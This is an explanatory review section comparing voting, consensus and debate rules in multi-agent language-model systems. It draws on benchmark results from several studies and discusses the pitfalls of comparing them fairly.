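| Law | 87.7% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 90.0% |

Higher accuracy required little human work in physics, but in law people would have to handle almost 94% of the questions. The shortlist wouldn't help them much, since in the last round it contained an average of 6.9 of the ten options.

The 95% guarantee applies only to a round that the designer chooses in advance. It doesn't cover stopping at the first round with a single remaining option, because that choice depends on the results. The accuracy figures in the table were measured on these questions, and without the guarantee they may not hold for others.

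### How the fallback changes the reported accuracy

The same votes can produce very different scores under the same strict rule. Suppose a system requires unanimity from the earlier group of five independent agents, who don't debate. Each agent is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, and all five agree on 17.1% of them.

| What happens to split votes | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| The score leaves them out | 98.6% |
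| The majority answer wins | 83.7% |
| The first agent's answer wins | 70.0% |
| They count as wrong | 16.8% |

The 70% is exactly a single agent's accuracy. The system uses the first agent's answer when the agents split, and when they are unanimous that is also the group's answer, so the other four agents have no effect on the result. Similarly, unanimity with a majority fallback gives the same answers as a majority vote on the final ballots, so requiring unanimity can make a difference only by prolonging the debate.

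A test of a strict rule therefore needs to report how often groups reached a decision under it and how accurate those decisions were, as well as the overall score. In the trading game, groups under unanimity averaged 48% of the highest possible score after ten rounds, compared with 80% under absolute majority. But only 62% of the unanimity groups ever agreed, and the rest kept the starting position, in which nobody had received any goods. If the groups that never agreed scored zero, the groups that did agree averaged 78%, so nearly the whole gap came from groups that never made a deal.

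## Comparing the rules in controlled experiments

A fair comparison of the rules keeps the agents, questions and prompts the same and changes only how the group decides. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tests seven decision methods this way, with two models on six datasets.

### Seven decision methods

In each discussion, three copies of Llama 3 with different personas took turns. The first agent drafted an answer, and the others commented on it or improved it. Four of the methods ended with a vote among the agents' final answers:

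- Simple voting gives each agent one vote, so it is a plurality rule.
- Ranked voting adds up each answer's positions in the agents' rankings.
- Cumulative voting lets each agent divide up to 25 points among the answers.
- Approval voting lets each agent vote for as many answers as it likes.

The other three are the consensus methods described earlier, which end the discussion when more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents accept the current draft. The last agent then writes the final answer, using the latest messages.

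MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA mainly test knowledge. Kaesberg and colleagues classed the other three as reasoning datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps, and MuSR has murder mysteries. SQuAD 2.0 asks for information from a passage, and sometimes the correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain it. The researchers drew between 152 and 375 questions from each dataset and ran every test three times.

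With the 8-billion-parameter model, voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on the reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on the knowledge tasks. These averages leave out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision.

### Two datasets produce the reasoning result

Kaesberg's master's thesis gives the scores in more detail. It is dated December 2024 but appeared online only in July 2026. It describes the same runs as the paper, so it isn't a replication. One of its summary boxes reverses the main finding by listing voting as better on knowledge tasks, but its abstract and tables agree with the paper. The table below gives one average for the three voting methods and another for the three consensus methods. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer.

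| Dataset | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |

With the small model, voting led by 26.4 points on MuSR, 13.1 on SQuAD and 0.2 on StrategyQA. These gaps average 13.2 points, the headline figure, and two-thirds of that comes from MuSR.

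The MuSR gap reflects a formatting problem. The small model often failed to follow the prompt on this dataset, both under consensus and when it answered alone. Alone, it scored 25.8%, although guessing would score about 50% because each mystery has two suspects. Consensus also scored well below 50%, and voting scored only slightly above it. With the 70B model, which followed the prompt, consensus scored 1.3 points higher than voting.

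The SQuAD gap persists with the larger model, at 13.5 points, mostly because consensus lowered the score. The 70B model scored 69.5 on its own, almost the same as with voting, but 56.4 with consensus. With the small model, Kaesberg found that voting did better on questions whose passage contained the answer, and consensus did better on the rest. The thesis suggests that a misleading passage can lead one agent to a wrong answer that then wins votes, whereas consensus requires several agents in a row to accept it. But the same pattern would appear if consensus groups declared more questions unanswerable, whether or not they were. Since most of the sampled questions had answers, this would lower the overall score, and a sample with more unanswerable questions would narrow the gap.

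The thesis also includes a dataset that the paper leaves out, a set of hard competition mathematics problems with open answers. With the 70B model, discussion lowered the score from 26.5% for a single agent to 23.2% with consensus and 12.0% with voting. Adding this dataset to the reasoning group would cut voting's average lead over consensus from 13.2 to 9.6 points with the small model, and from 4.4 to 0.5 with the large one.

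Consensus's lead on knowledge tasks also shrank with the larger model, from 2.8 points to 0.7. Simple voting, the plurality rule, did better than the average of the voting methods. With the 70B model, it beat the consensus methods by an average of 0.9 points on the three knowledge datasets.

### Majority and supermajority were the same rule

With three agents, the majority and supermajority methods both stop when two agree, because two of three is 66.7%, which exceeds both the 50% and 66% thresholds. *MALLM* (2025), which describes the software used in the experiment, confirms these thresholds. The two methods also ended discussions in the first turn about equally often. On MMLU with the small model, 80.0% of majority discussions and 79.3% of supermajority discussions ended then, compared with 59.5% under unanimity.

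The duplication is useful because it shows how much scores vary when the rule stays the same. These are the results for the 70B model:

| Dataset | Plurality | More than 50% | More than 66% | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.5 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.5 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| GPQA | 45.7 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 45.3 |
| StrategyQA | 81.2 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 78.1 |
| MuSR | 59.3 | 61.3 | 60.2 | 61.3 |
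| SQuAD 2.0 | 69.5 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 56.7 |

Across both models and all six datasets, the two identical rules differed by an average of 1.75 points and by as much as 3.9. The 50% rule and unanimity differed by only 1.0 point on average, so the experiment provides no evidence that raising the threshold from two agents to three changed accuracy. Most differences between plurality and the consensus rules are also within the noise, except on SQuAD and, with the small model, on MuSR.

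The threshold may have mattered little because the agents agreed so readily. On MMLU with the small model, discussions averaged 1.7 turns under the unanimity rule and 1.3 under the 50% rule. Fewer than 3% of the unanimity discussions lasted until the fifth and last turn.

Kaesberg tested this readiness to agree by showing individual agents a group's final answer and asking whether they accepted it. Agents who couldn't see the discussion rejected about 20% of answers on three datasets and about 70% on StrategyQA. When they could read the discussion, they rejected only about 10%. Some of the rejected answers were right, and on average the agents' replacements slightly lowered accuracy. In another version, a different model wrote deliberately wrong answers. Agents rejected nearly all of these on SQuAD and about 90% on StrategyQA, but only around 60% on the two MMLU datasets. An agent's acceptance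 of an answer is therefore fairly weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### Why voting took more rounds

On MMLU, the voting methods took 3.38 turns on average and the consensus methods took 1.42. Most of that difference comes from the experiment's design, which required three turns of discussion before the first vote but let consensus groups stop after one. Simple voting reached a decision at the first permitted vote in 99.3% of cases. Without approval voting, the average for the voting methods would be about 3.06 turns.

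The design also makes it hard to tell whether the method of counting or the length of the discussion caused a difference in accuracy. On the mathematics problems, where voting did badly, more than 90% of the majority-rule discussions ended in the first turn, while the voting groups always continued to the third turn. The extra discussion, rather than the vote itself, could explain the voting groups' low score.

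Other tests by Kaesberg and colleagues support this possibility. On StrategyQA, they varied the number of turns before a simple vote and found that accuracy tended to fall as discussions grew longer, although the results were noisy. They attribute the decline to drift, in which agents gradually move away from the original question. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of agents. Kaesberg and colleagues think this is because the agents' personas give a larger group a wider range of expertise, but a larger group also collects more answers, which can help even without personas.

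Voting was also slower than consensus. According to the thesis, voting methods took about 15 times as long as a single agent reasoning step by step, and consensus methods took about five times as long. These timings are rough because they include waiting for the server. Allowing a vote after the first turn would probably remove much of the difference, and Kaesberg suggests testing a preliminary vote on whether the agents are ready to decide.

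### Approval ballots and ties

Approval voting produced no decision on 59% of the MMLU questions with the small model and 89% with the large one. The agents approved too many answers. If all three agents approve all three answers, each answer has three votes, and more discussion is unlikely to break the tie because it tends to make the agents more alike. Simple voting makes ties much rarer because each agent must choose one answer.

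After five turns without a decision, the system used one agent's answer. This should have been about as accurate as a single agent, but with the 70B model it was far less accurate. Approval voting scored 50.2% on MMLU, where a single agent scored 72.7%. On StrategyQA it scored 46.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Ties alone can't explain such low scores. Long discussions may have led the agents to wrong answers, or the text that the system returned may often have lacked a usable answer. Most of the results depend on the fallback, so they provide little evidence about approval voting as a way to count votes.

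### Getting more independent answers

In the main experiment, only the first agent had to write an answer from scratch, so even simple voting was not a vote on independent answers. Kaesberg and colleagues tried two ways to change this. In All-Agents Drafting, each agent first writes its own draft. Collective Improvement also starts with separate drafts, but all the agents then revise at the same time instead of in turns, as in Du and colleagues' procedure.

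The thesis also changes the prompts in two ways. One change tells agents to criticise each other's answers, and the other lets them share their reasoning but not their solutions. The table gives average accuracy on StrategyQA and the embedding similarity (maximum 1) of the agents' final answers.

| Discussion | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.3% | not reported |
| All-Agents Drafting | 62.8% | 0.870 |
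| Collective Improvement | 65.7% | 0.845 |
| Critical prompt | 59.4% | 0.843 |
| Reasoning only | 51.9% | 0.916 |

Kaesberg and colleagues report a gain of 3.3 points from All-Agents Drafting, although the two averages they print differ by 4.5. Collective Improvement did better, but it doesn't work with the consensus methods, which need agents to take turns so that each can respond to the one before.

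The critical prompt made answers as varied as Collective Improvement did but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so variety alone does not ensure a large gain. Collective Improvement produces variety by letting agents work separately, while the critical prompt may produce it by making agents reject good answers.

Changing the information on the ballot had no clear effect. In further tests, Kaesberg used ballots that showed who had written each answer, how confident the writers were, relevant passages from Wikipedia or the whole discussion. On every dataset tested, the results stayed within one standard deviation of each other.

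The thesis also tested a judge, a new agent that reads the three final answers and writes its own. With the 70B model, the judge scored 82.9% on StrategyQA, the highest of any method, and 64.2% on MuSR, higher than all the voting and consensus methods. Both margins were small. On SQuAD it scored 65.7, between consensus and voting, and on MMLU it trailed simple voting by 3.3 points.

### Trading with a veto

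Kaesberg's agents all had the same goal, to find the right answer. In the trading game run by Cho and colleagues, the agents' interests conflicted. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini divided three goods, with 100 units of each, and each agent preferred a different good. If agent 1 receives amounts a, b and c of the goods and prefers the first, its utility, or the value of its share, is

u = a^0.8 × b^0.1 × c^0.1.

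The researchers told each of the three agents to maximise its own utility. They also measured the group's total utility, but didn't tell the agents that this was a goal. The agents owned nothing at the start, so a group that never agreed ended with nothing. The following worked examples show how total utility can differ from fairness, which is the lowest utility in the group divided by the highest.

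| Division of the goods | Utilities | Total, as share of the maximum | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent gets 80 of its favourite and 10 of each other good | 52.8, 52.8, 52.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Even split | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 63% | 100% |
| Two agents divide everything between them | 68.2, 68.2, 0 | 86% | 0% |
| One agent gets everything | 100, 0, 0 | 63% | 0% |

Under majority rule, two agents can pass the third division, which gives each of them more than they would get from the division that is best for the whole group. The excluded agent can't stop them. Under unanimity, any agent can block a division. This protects each agent from a bad deal, but it also makes every deal harder to reach, because an agent can reject a division that would benefit everyone.

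Both effects appear in the results, which are averages over 100 games of ten rounds.

| Rule | Total utility after round 3 | Total utility after round 10 | Fairness | Rounds without a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 33.9% | 48.5% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Absolute majority | 79.9% | 79.6% | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| Plurality | 78.7% | 77.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% |

As described in the previous section, only 62% of the unanimity groups ever made a deal, and those that did performed about as well as groups under majority rule. Unanimity groups rarely changed a deal once they had one, averaging 0.7 changes in ten rounds, counting the first deal as a change.

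The fairness ratio is undefined when every agent has nothing, so the average for unanimity depends on how those groups were counted. If they were counted as perfectly fair, the groups that made a deal had an average fairness of about 81%, still well above the 64% under majority rule.

The difference between majority and plurality is less certain. With three agents and one vote each, the two rules can give different results only when someone abstains. If two agents abstain, a single vote is enough under plurality but not under absolute majority. Total utility differed by 2.7 points, less than twice the standard error. The agents also knew which rule applied, and this might have changed how they bargained.

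Stronger models did not show the same trade-off between total utility and fairness. In 30 games under majority rule, Llama 3.1 70B reached 96.7% of the maximum total utility and 87.7% fairness, so its groups were about as fair without a veto as GPT-4o-mini's were with one. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 64.1% on total utility and 97.6% on fairness, close to the result of an even split. Cho and colleagues tested these models only under majority rule, so it is unclear how often the models would agree under unanimity.

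*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) found a similar pattern. In 24 cases where the agents' interests conflicted, majority rule changed the existing arrangement 15 times and unanimity changed it twice, both times to everyone's benefit. Across the study's 18 games, unanimity reduced harmful exclusion by 41.7 percentage points.

The same study found that agents missed many deals for reasons other than conflicting interests. In another 60 games, all under unanimity, it compared a display that included counts with one that only restated the voting threshold. In 26 games, a mutually beneficial deal passed only with the counts, and in one game it passed only without them. A better prompt may therefore prevent some deadlocks without weakening the veto.

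These findings don't carry over directly to questions with a right answer. When agents divide goods, a deal can be good for two of them and bad for the third, so it matters who consents. On a factual question, all the agents have the same goal, and a veto can improve the result only if dissenters tend to be right or if further discussion corrects the majority. A failed vote also does more harm in the trading game, where the agents receive nothing, than in a question-answering system that can fall back on the plurality answer. On the film-rating task, where the agents shared a goal, the average errors under the three rules differed by at most 0.04 stars after ten rounds.

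### Law questions and model size

In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared consensus and voting on 264 yes-or-no questions about the Japanese Civil Code. (They are a different team from the one behind the message filter described earlier.) Each question gives a statement and one or more articles of the code, and the agents decide whether the statement follows from the articles. The agents were three copies of one model with different personas, and the researchers ran each test three times.

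Under the consensus method, the agents discuss until they are unanimous. If they reach the turn limit, an answer with more than 66% support wins. Under the voting method, the agents discuss for a fixed number of rounds, such as three, and then rank the proposed solutions. If there is a tie, they discuss for one more round and vote again.

| Model | One agent | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
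| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus beat voting by 3.4 and 3.7 points with the two larger models, while voting beat consensus by 2.1 and 4.0 points with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that larger models can find and correct errors in each other's arguments, while smaller ones adopt the first answer too easily and so do better when they vote separately.

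Four models are too few to establish a rule about size. The variation between runs was often as large as the gaps, with standard deviations of up to 3.2 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a poor example of a large model, since it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The results also conflict with those of Kaesberg and colleagues, whose small model did better with consensus on the knowledge tasks and whose large model showed almost no difference. The two studies used different tasks, model generations and voting methods, any of which could explain the conflict.

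The threshold can explain little of the difference in the law experiment, because with three agents and two possible answers, at least two always agree unless one abstains. The fallback therefore works as a simple majority, and a vote on the answers themselves would produce the same winner. The procedures differ in how long the agents talk and whether they respond to a draft or rank separate solutions.

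Debating for a fixed number of rounds can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one debate, three agents judged whether a person who holds land or a building as security pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three correctly answered yes in the first round. In the second, one objected that the article given to them doesn't mention contracts, and the other two followed, so the group's final answer was no. Stopping at unanimity would have kept the right answer. In another case, however, the first agent misread an exception and the others agreed at once, so stopping early would have preserved the mistake.

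More agents and more rounds had effects similar to those Kaesberg and colleagues found. With Qwen3-8B and ranked voting, accuracy rose slightly as the group grew from two agents to five and fell as the discussion lengthened from one round to five.

Separate votes also show disagreement that a consensus method may hide. Nguyen and colleagues report that unanimous votes by their "mid-tier" models were right about 70% of the time. The models split on about a quarter of the questions, and those votes were right 48% of the time. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 65%, so they probably describe Llama 3.1 8B rather than Qwen3-8B, which was right far more often.

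### Which rule did better

The table lists the comparisons. For the work of Kaesberg and colleagues, "voting" and "consensus" are each an average over three methods. Scores are percentages, except for SQuAD and the film ratings.

| Source | Task | Model | Better rule | If the agents don't agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaesberg and colleagues | MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA | Llama 3 8B | consensus, 40.3 to 37.5 | tied votes: another round, then the first agent's answer |
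| Kaesberg and colleagues | the same three | Llama 3 70B | about equal: consensus 58.4, voting 57.7 | the same |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | StrategyQA | both | about equal | the same |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | MuSR | Llama 3 8B | voting, 54.8 to 28.4, but consensus had formatting failures | the same |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | MuSR | Llama 3 70B | about equal: consensus 60.9, voting 59.6 | the same |
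| Kaesberg and colleagues | SQuAD 2.0 | both | voting, by 13.1 and 13.5 F1 points | the same |
| Kaesberg, thesis | competition mathematics | Llama 3 70B | consensus, 23.2 to 12.0 | the same |
| Cho and colleagues | trading, total utility | GPT-4o-mini | majority 79.6, plurality 77.0, unanimity 48.5 | the old division stays |
| Cho and colleagues | trading, fairness | GPT-4o-mini | unanimity 88.0, majority 64.0, plurality 58.1 | the old division stays |
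| Cho and colleagues | film ratings, error in stars | GPT-4o-mini | about equal: plurality 0.84, majority 0.86, unanimity 0.88 | the old prediction stays |
| L-MAD | Japanese Civil Code | Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32B | consensus, by 3.7 and 3.4 points | consensus: two of three agents; voting: one more round |
| L-MAD | Japanese Civil Code | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | ranked voting, by 2.1 and 4.0 points | the same |

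## Testing whether debate beats a vote without discussion

A debate usually ends with a vote, so a good score could come from the discussion or from having several answers to count. A fair test compares debate with a vote without discussion, using the same model, questions and number of model calls. Three agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds make nine calls, so their debate should be compared with a vote over nine independent answers.

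Equal calls still give debate more computing, because debating agents also read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate. For n agents and D debate rounds in which each agent reads the others' latest answers, the number is

n(D + 1) + D × n(n − 1) × r,

where r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the question and the answer. If the two are equally long, r is 1/2, and the nine-call debate uses as many tokens as 15 independent answers.

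A debate and a vote can rarely be matched on calls, tokens, time and money all at once, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a one-way rule. A debate has shown a benefit over a vote only if it wins when the vote had at least as many resources. If it loses to a vote with no more resources, it has shown no benefit from discussion. Many published wins don't meet this standard. In an audit of nine studies, 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer also included a baseline with repeated answers. In 53 of them, the win disappeared against that baseline.

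### An equal-call test from 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo and the prompts from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which had reported gains from debate. They used the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems instead of a sample of 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

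| Answers generated per problem | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one debate round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two debate rounds) |

Debate was less than a point more accurate than a vote among three answers, and less accurate than a vote among as many answers as the debate generated. The vote's lead at six answers was 2.1 points, which could be chance because it is only about one and a half standard errors. At nine answers the lead was 5.2 points, or nearly four standard errors. The second round of debate used three more calls per problem and did not improve accuracy, while three more independent answers raised the vote's accuracy by 2.9 points.

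Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works much like a vote, except that the models weigh the answers instead of a program counting them. They also found that GPT-3.5 judged its own reasoning poorly. When it reviewed its GSM8K answers without outside help, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues widened the comparison to seven benchmarks. Besides arithmetic and GSM8K, they used two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and HH-RLHF. In HellaSwag, the agents pick the most plausible continuation of a text. In HH-RLHF, they pick the more helpful or harmless of two texts, and the program compares their choice with a human's.

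Five agents debated for two, three or five rounds in one of three layouts. In the open layout, every agent read all the others' answers, and in the sparse layout, the agents formed a ring. In the centralised layout, one agent combined the others' responses into an updated answer each round. For each model, the table shows the plain vote and the debate with the highest average.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, open debate, two rounds | Llama 3.1 8B, vote | Llama 3.1 8B, sparse debate, two rounds |
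|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 126 | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| HellaSwag | 300 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 75.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 300 | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.7% |
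| Average | | 76.9% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Single agents averaged 72.1% with Qwen and 62.0% with Llama, so most of the improvement over one agent came from collecting several answers. With both models, the centralised layout did worse than a single agent. The open layout's average fell as the debate went on, from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five with Qwen, and from 69.3% to 67.6% with Llama.

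The vote's lead over debate with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic. Without that task, the vote averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Debate is ahead on medicine, logic, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF, and far behind on the two mathematics tasks. With Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points without arithmetic, so its advantage with that model does not come from arithmetic alone.

The vote used five calls and a two-round open debate used 15. Debate's losses therefore count against it, but its wins don't show that discussion helped, because the extra calls could explain them. Debate's 2.7-point lead on CommonsenseQA is only eight questions, and a vote among 15 answers might have erased that lead.

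Choi and colleagues also compared debate with voting in smaller tests. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the best debate scored 94.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 94.3%, and the two tied on HellaSwag. Three GPT-4 agents did slightly better with debate on CommonsenseQA, 87.9% to 87.2%, and no better on three other tasks. When the Qwen2.5-7B agents had different personas, open debate beat the vote on medicine, 84.2% to 82.4%, but lost on GSM8K, 80.3% to 93.7%.

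### Why counting answers leaves belief unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a tally. Suppose each of five identical agents starts with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Each gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. In a debate round, every agent sees all five answers, including its own, and adds one to its tally for an answer each time that answer appears.

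1. Of the five answers, three are right on average and two are wrong.
2. Adding them to the old tally of 3 to 2 gives an average of 6 to 4.
3. The new total is always 10, so the expected share for the right answer is 6/10, which is again 0.6.

The same holds for any tally. Let a be the count for the right answer, s the total and p = a/s the right answer's share. If the agent sees m answers, mp of them are right on average, and the expected new share is

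(a + mp)/(s + m) = (sp + mp)/(s + m) = p.

Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Gains and losses in the share of right answers cancel when averaged over all possible outcomes, but a single debate can still move the share a long way. It rises to 0.8 if all five answers are right, making the tally 8 to 2, and falls to 0.3 if all five are wrong, making it 3 to 7. The next round starts from the new tally, so an early run of wrong answers affects later rounds.

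The theorem is about one agent's belief, but the group's vote becomes slightly less accurate. In the example, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the debate. Afterwards, all five have the same new tally, which may by chance lean toward or away from the right answer, and a majority of their next answers is right 66.7% of the time on average. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the vote is weaker because their errors are more alike.

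The result holds only if each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents in the open layout meet this condition. A ring can violate it, because neighbours see different answers and their tallies diverge.

The measurements support the theorem only partly. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual Qwen agents over five rounds of open debate. On medicine, accuracy began and ended at about 80%, and on CommonsenseQA it rose by only one percentage point. On formal logic, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

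These figures also start at round 1, the first debate round in the paper's notation. A Qwen agent averaged 54.0% on arithmetic in that round, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone. On GSM8K the figures were 77.4% and 87.1%. Much of the loss on mathematics therefore seems to have come in the first exchange, before the flat stretch in accuracy that the paper presents as evidence of a martingale. Reading the other agents' responses may have confused the agents, but formatting may also have lowered the scores. The program stopped every response at 512 tokens and looked for the answer at the end, so an agent that discussed its peers at length could have been cut off before giving its answer.

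### What the counting argument leaves out

The tally model counts an answer with a flawless proof the same as a guess. Real agents also read each other's reasoning. If four agents forget to convert minutes to hours and the fifth points this out, the others can check the step and change their answers. The model would treat that message as one vote against four. It also can't describe a debate in which the agents reach an answer that none of them had considered, because an answer that starts with no weight never gets any.

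The theorem shows what happens if agents only count answers, but whether they do has to be measured. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, which treats debate as inference about a hidden concept and proves that, under certain conditions, debate can beat the opening vote. The two results don't conflict, because they start from different assumptions.

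A simpler model allows for arguments without describing them. Let c be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a debate round (correction), and s the chance that a right agent becomes wrong (subversion). If a share p of the agents are right, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the expected change in one round is

(1 − p)c − ps,

which is positive only when p is below c/(c + s). Suppose debate corrects 30% of wrong agents and subverts 10% of right ones. The threshold is then 75%. Agents that are right 60% of the time gain six points, and agents that are right 90% of the time lose six. Real rates also depend on how many of the other agents are right, which this formula ignores, but it shows why debate can help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones.

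Debate can make each agent more accurate and still do worse than a vote without discussion. For example, if one round of debate raises each agent's accuracy from 60% to 66% and the agents then all agree, the group is right 66% of the time. A majority vote among five independent agents with the original 60% accuracy would be right 68.3% of the time.

### Protecting right answers during the debate

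If ordinary debate turns right answers wrong as often as it turns wrong answers right, a design that favors correction should do better. Choi and colleagues tested the extreme case with an oracle, a program that uses the answer key to keep an agent's answer fixed for the rest of the debate once it is right. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to 82.9% after five rounds of open debate, and accuracy on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%.

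No deployed system could use this method, and its score overstates what good arguments could achieve. Agents with wrong answers get a new attempt every round, while agents with right answers can never change them, so lucky guesses accumulate even if no agent learns anything.

Two variants use the majority answer instead of the answer key. In MAD-Conformist, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In MAD-Follower, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers again. Both averaged 76.3% after two rounds of open debate, compared with 73.3% for ordinary debate in the same test. About four-fifths of MAD-Conformist's gain came from arithmetic, where the score rose from 76% to 92%.

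Neither variant reached the plain vote's average of 76.9% in any of the layouts and lengths tested. Both pull the agents back toward the majority, so they mainly recover what the debate had lost, and they use at least three times as many calls.

### Diverse first answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that ordinary debate lacks the variety of opening views and the way to show each speaker's confidence that help human groups. They added both to debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B.

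For variety, the program draws ten answers and starts the debate with five that include as many different ones as possible. If eight of the ten are A, one is B and one is C, the debate starts with three As, one B and one C. This keeps the minority answers in the debate but shrinks A's lead, so the agents have to recognise the best answer by some means other than its popularity.

Each agent attaches a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. The researchers trained the models to give high scores to right answers and low scores to wrong ones, and to use the other agents' scores when revising. In the tally model, weighting answers by confidence breaks the martingale. If each right answer in the earlier 3-2 example adds 1.5 to the tally and each wrong one adds 1, the expected share for the right answer rises from 60% to about 65% in one round. This gain depends on agents being more confident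 when they are right.

The averages below cover GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with diverse first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Choosing diverse answers made the opening five include a correct one much more often (with Qwen, in 91.0% of cases instead of 79.2%). Final accuracy rose far less, and on the full MMLU this method scored about two points below the vote with both models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same two requirements in *When Debate Helps*: someone must propose the right answer when the majority is wrong, and the group must then be able to identify it.

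The improved debates beat the vote, but they used far more resources. Five answer rounds take 25 calls, and the diverse start adds five more, while the vote used only five. The confidence method also trained the models on four of the six benchmarks, and the comparison doesn't include a vote among independent answers from the trained models, so some of the gain could come from better individual answers. The confidence method also beat the vote on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not in the training, so familiarity with the benchmarks doesn't explain all of the gain.

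Zhu and colleagues also found that debate tended to help more on harder datasets, where the first answers were more varied. But for individual questions, variety correlated only very weakly with improvement (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama), so variety alone is a poor guide to which questions to debate.

### Newer models with equal calls

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate fairly with a vote by using nine answers from the same model for each method. They tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, several of which produce long reasoning before they answer. For debate, three copies of a model each answered once alone and then twice in debate. The vote used nine independent answers. Each task had 100 questions, and the table shows averages over the models.

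| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and voting performed about equally well on the first three tasks, and voting did better on CommonsenseQA. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, and nearly all of the extra tokens were text that the agents read.

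The agents learned from one another. Debate corrected an agent's wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, so the tally model's prediction of no average change was wrong here. The vote without discussion still did as well as debate, because counting nine independent answers also removes many individual errors.

An earlier version of the results made debate look worse because long transcripts filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. This left no room for an answer, and the program scored the blank replies as wrong. The problem affected five models, all of which reason at length. In a comparison across tasks and group sizes, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points. After Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with a larger window, the gap was less than 0.1 points.

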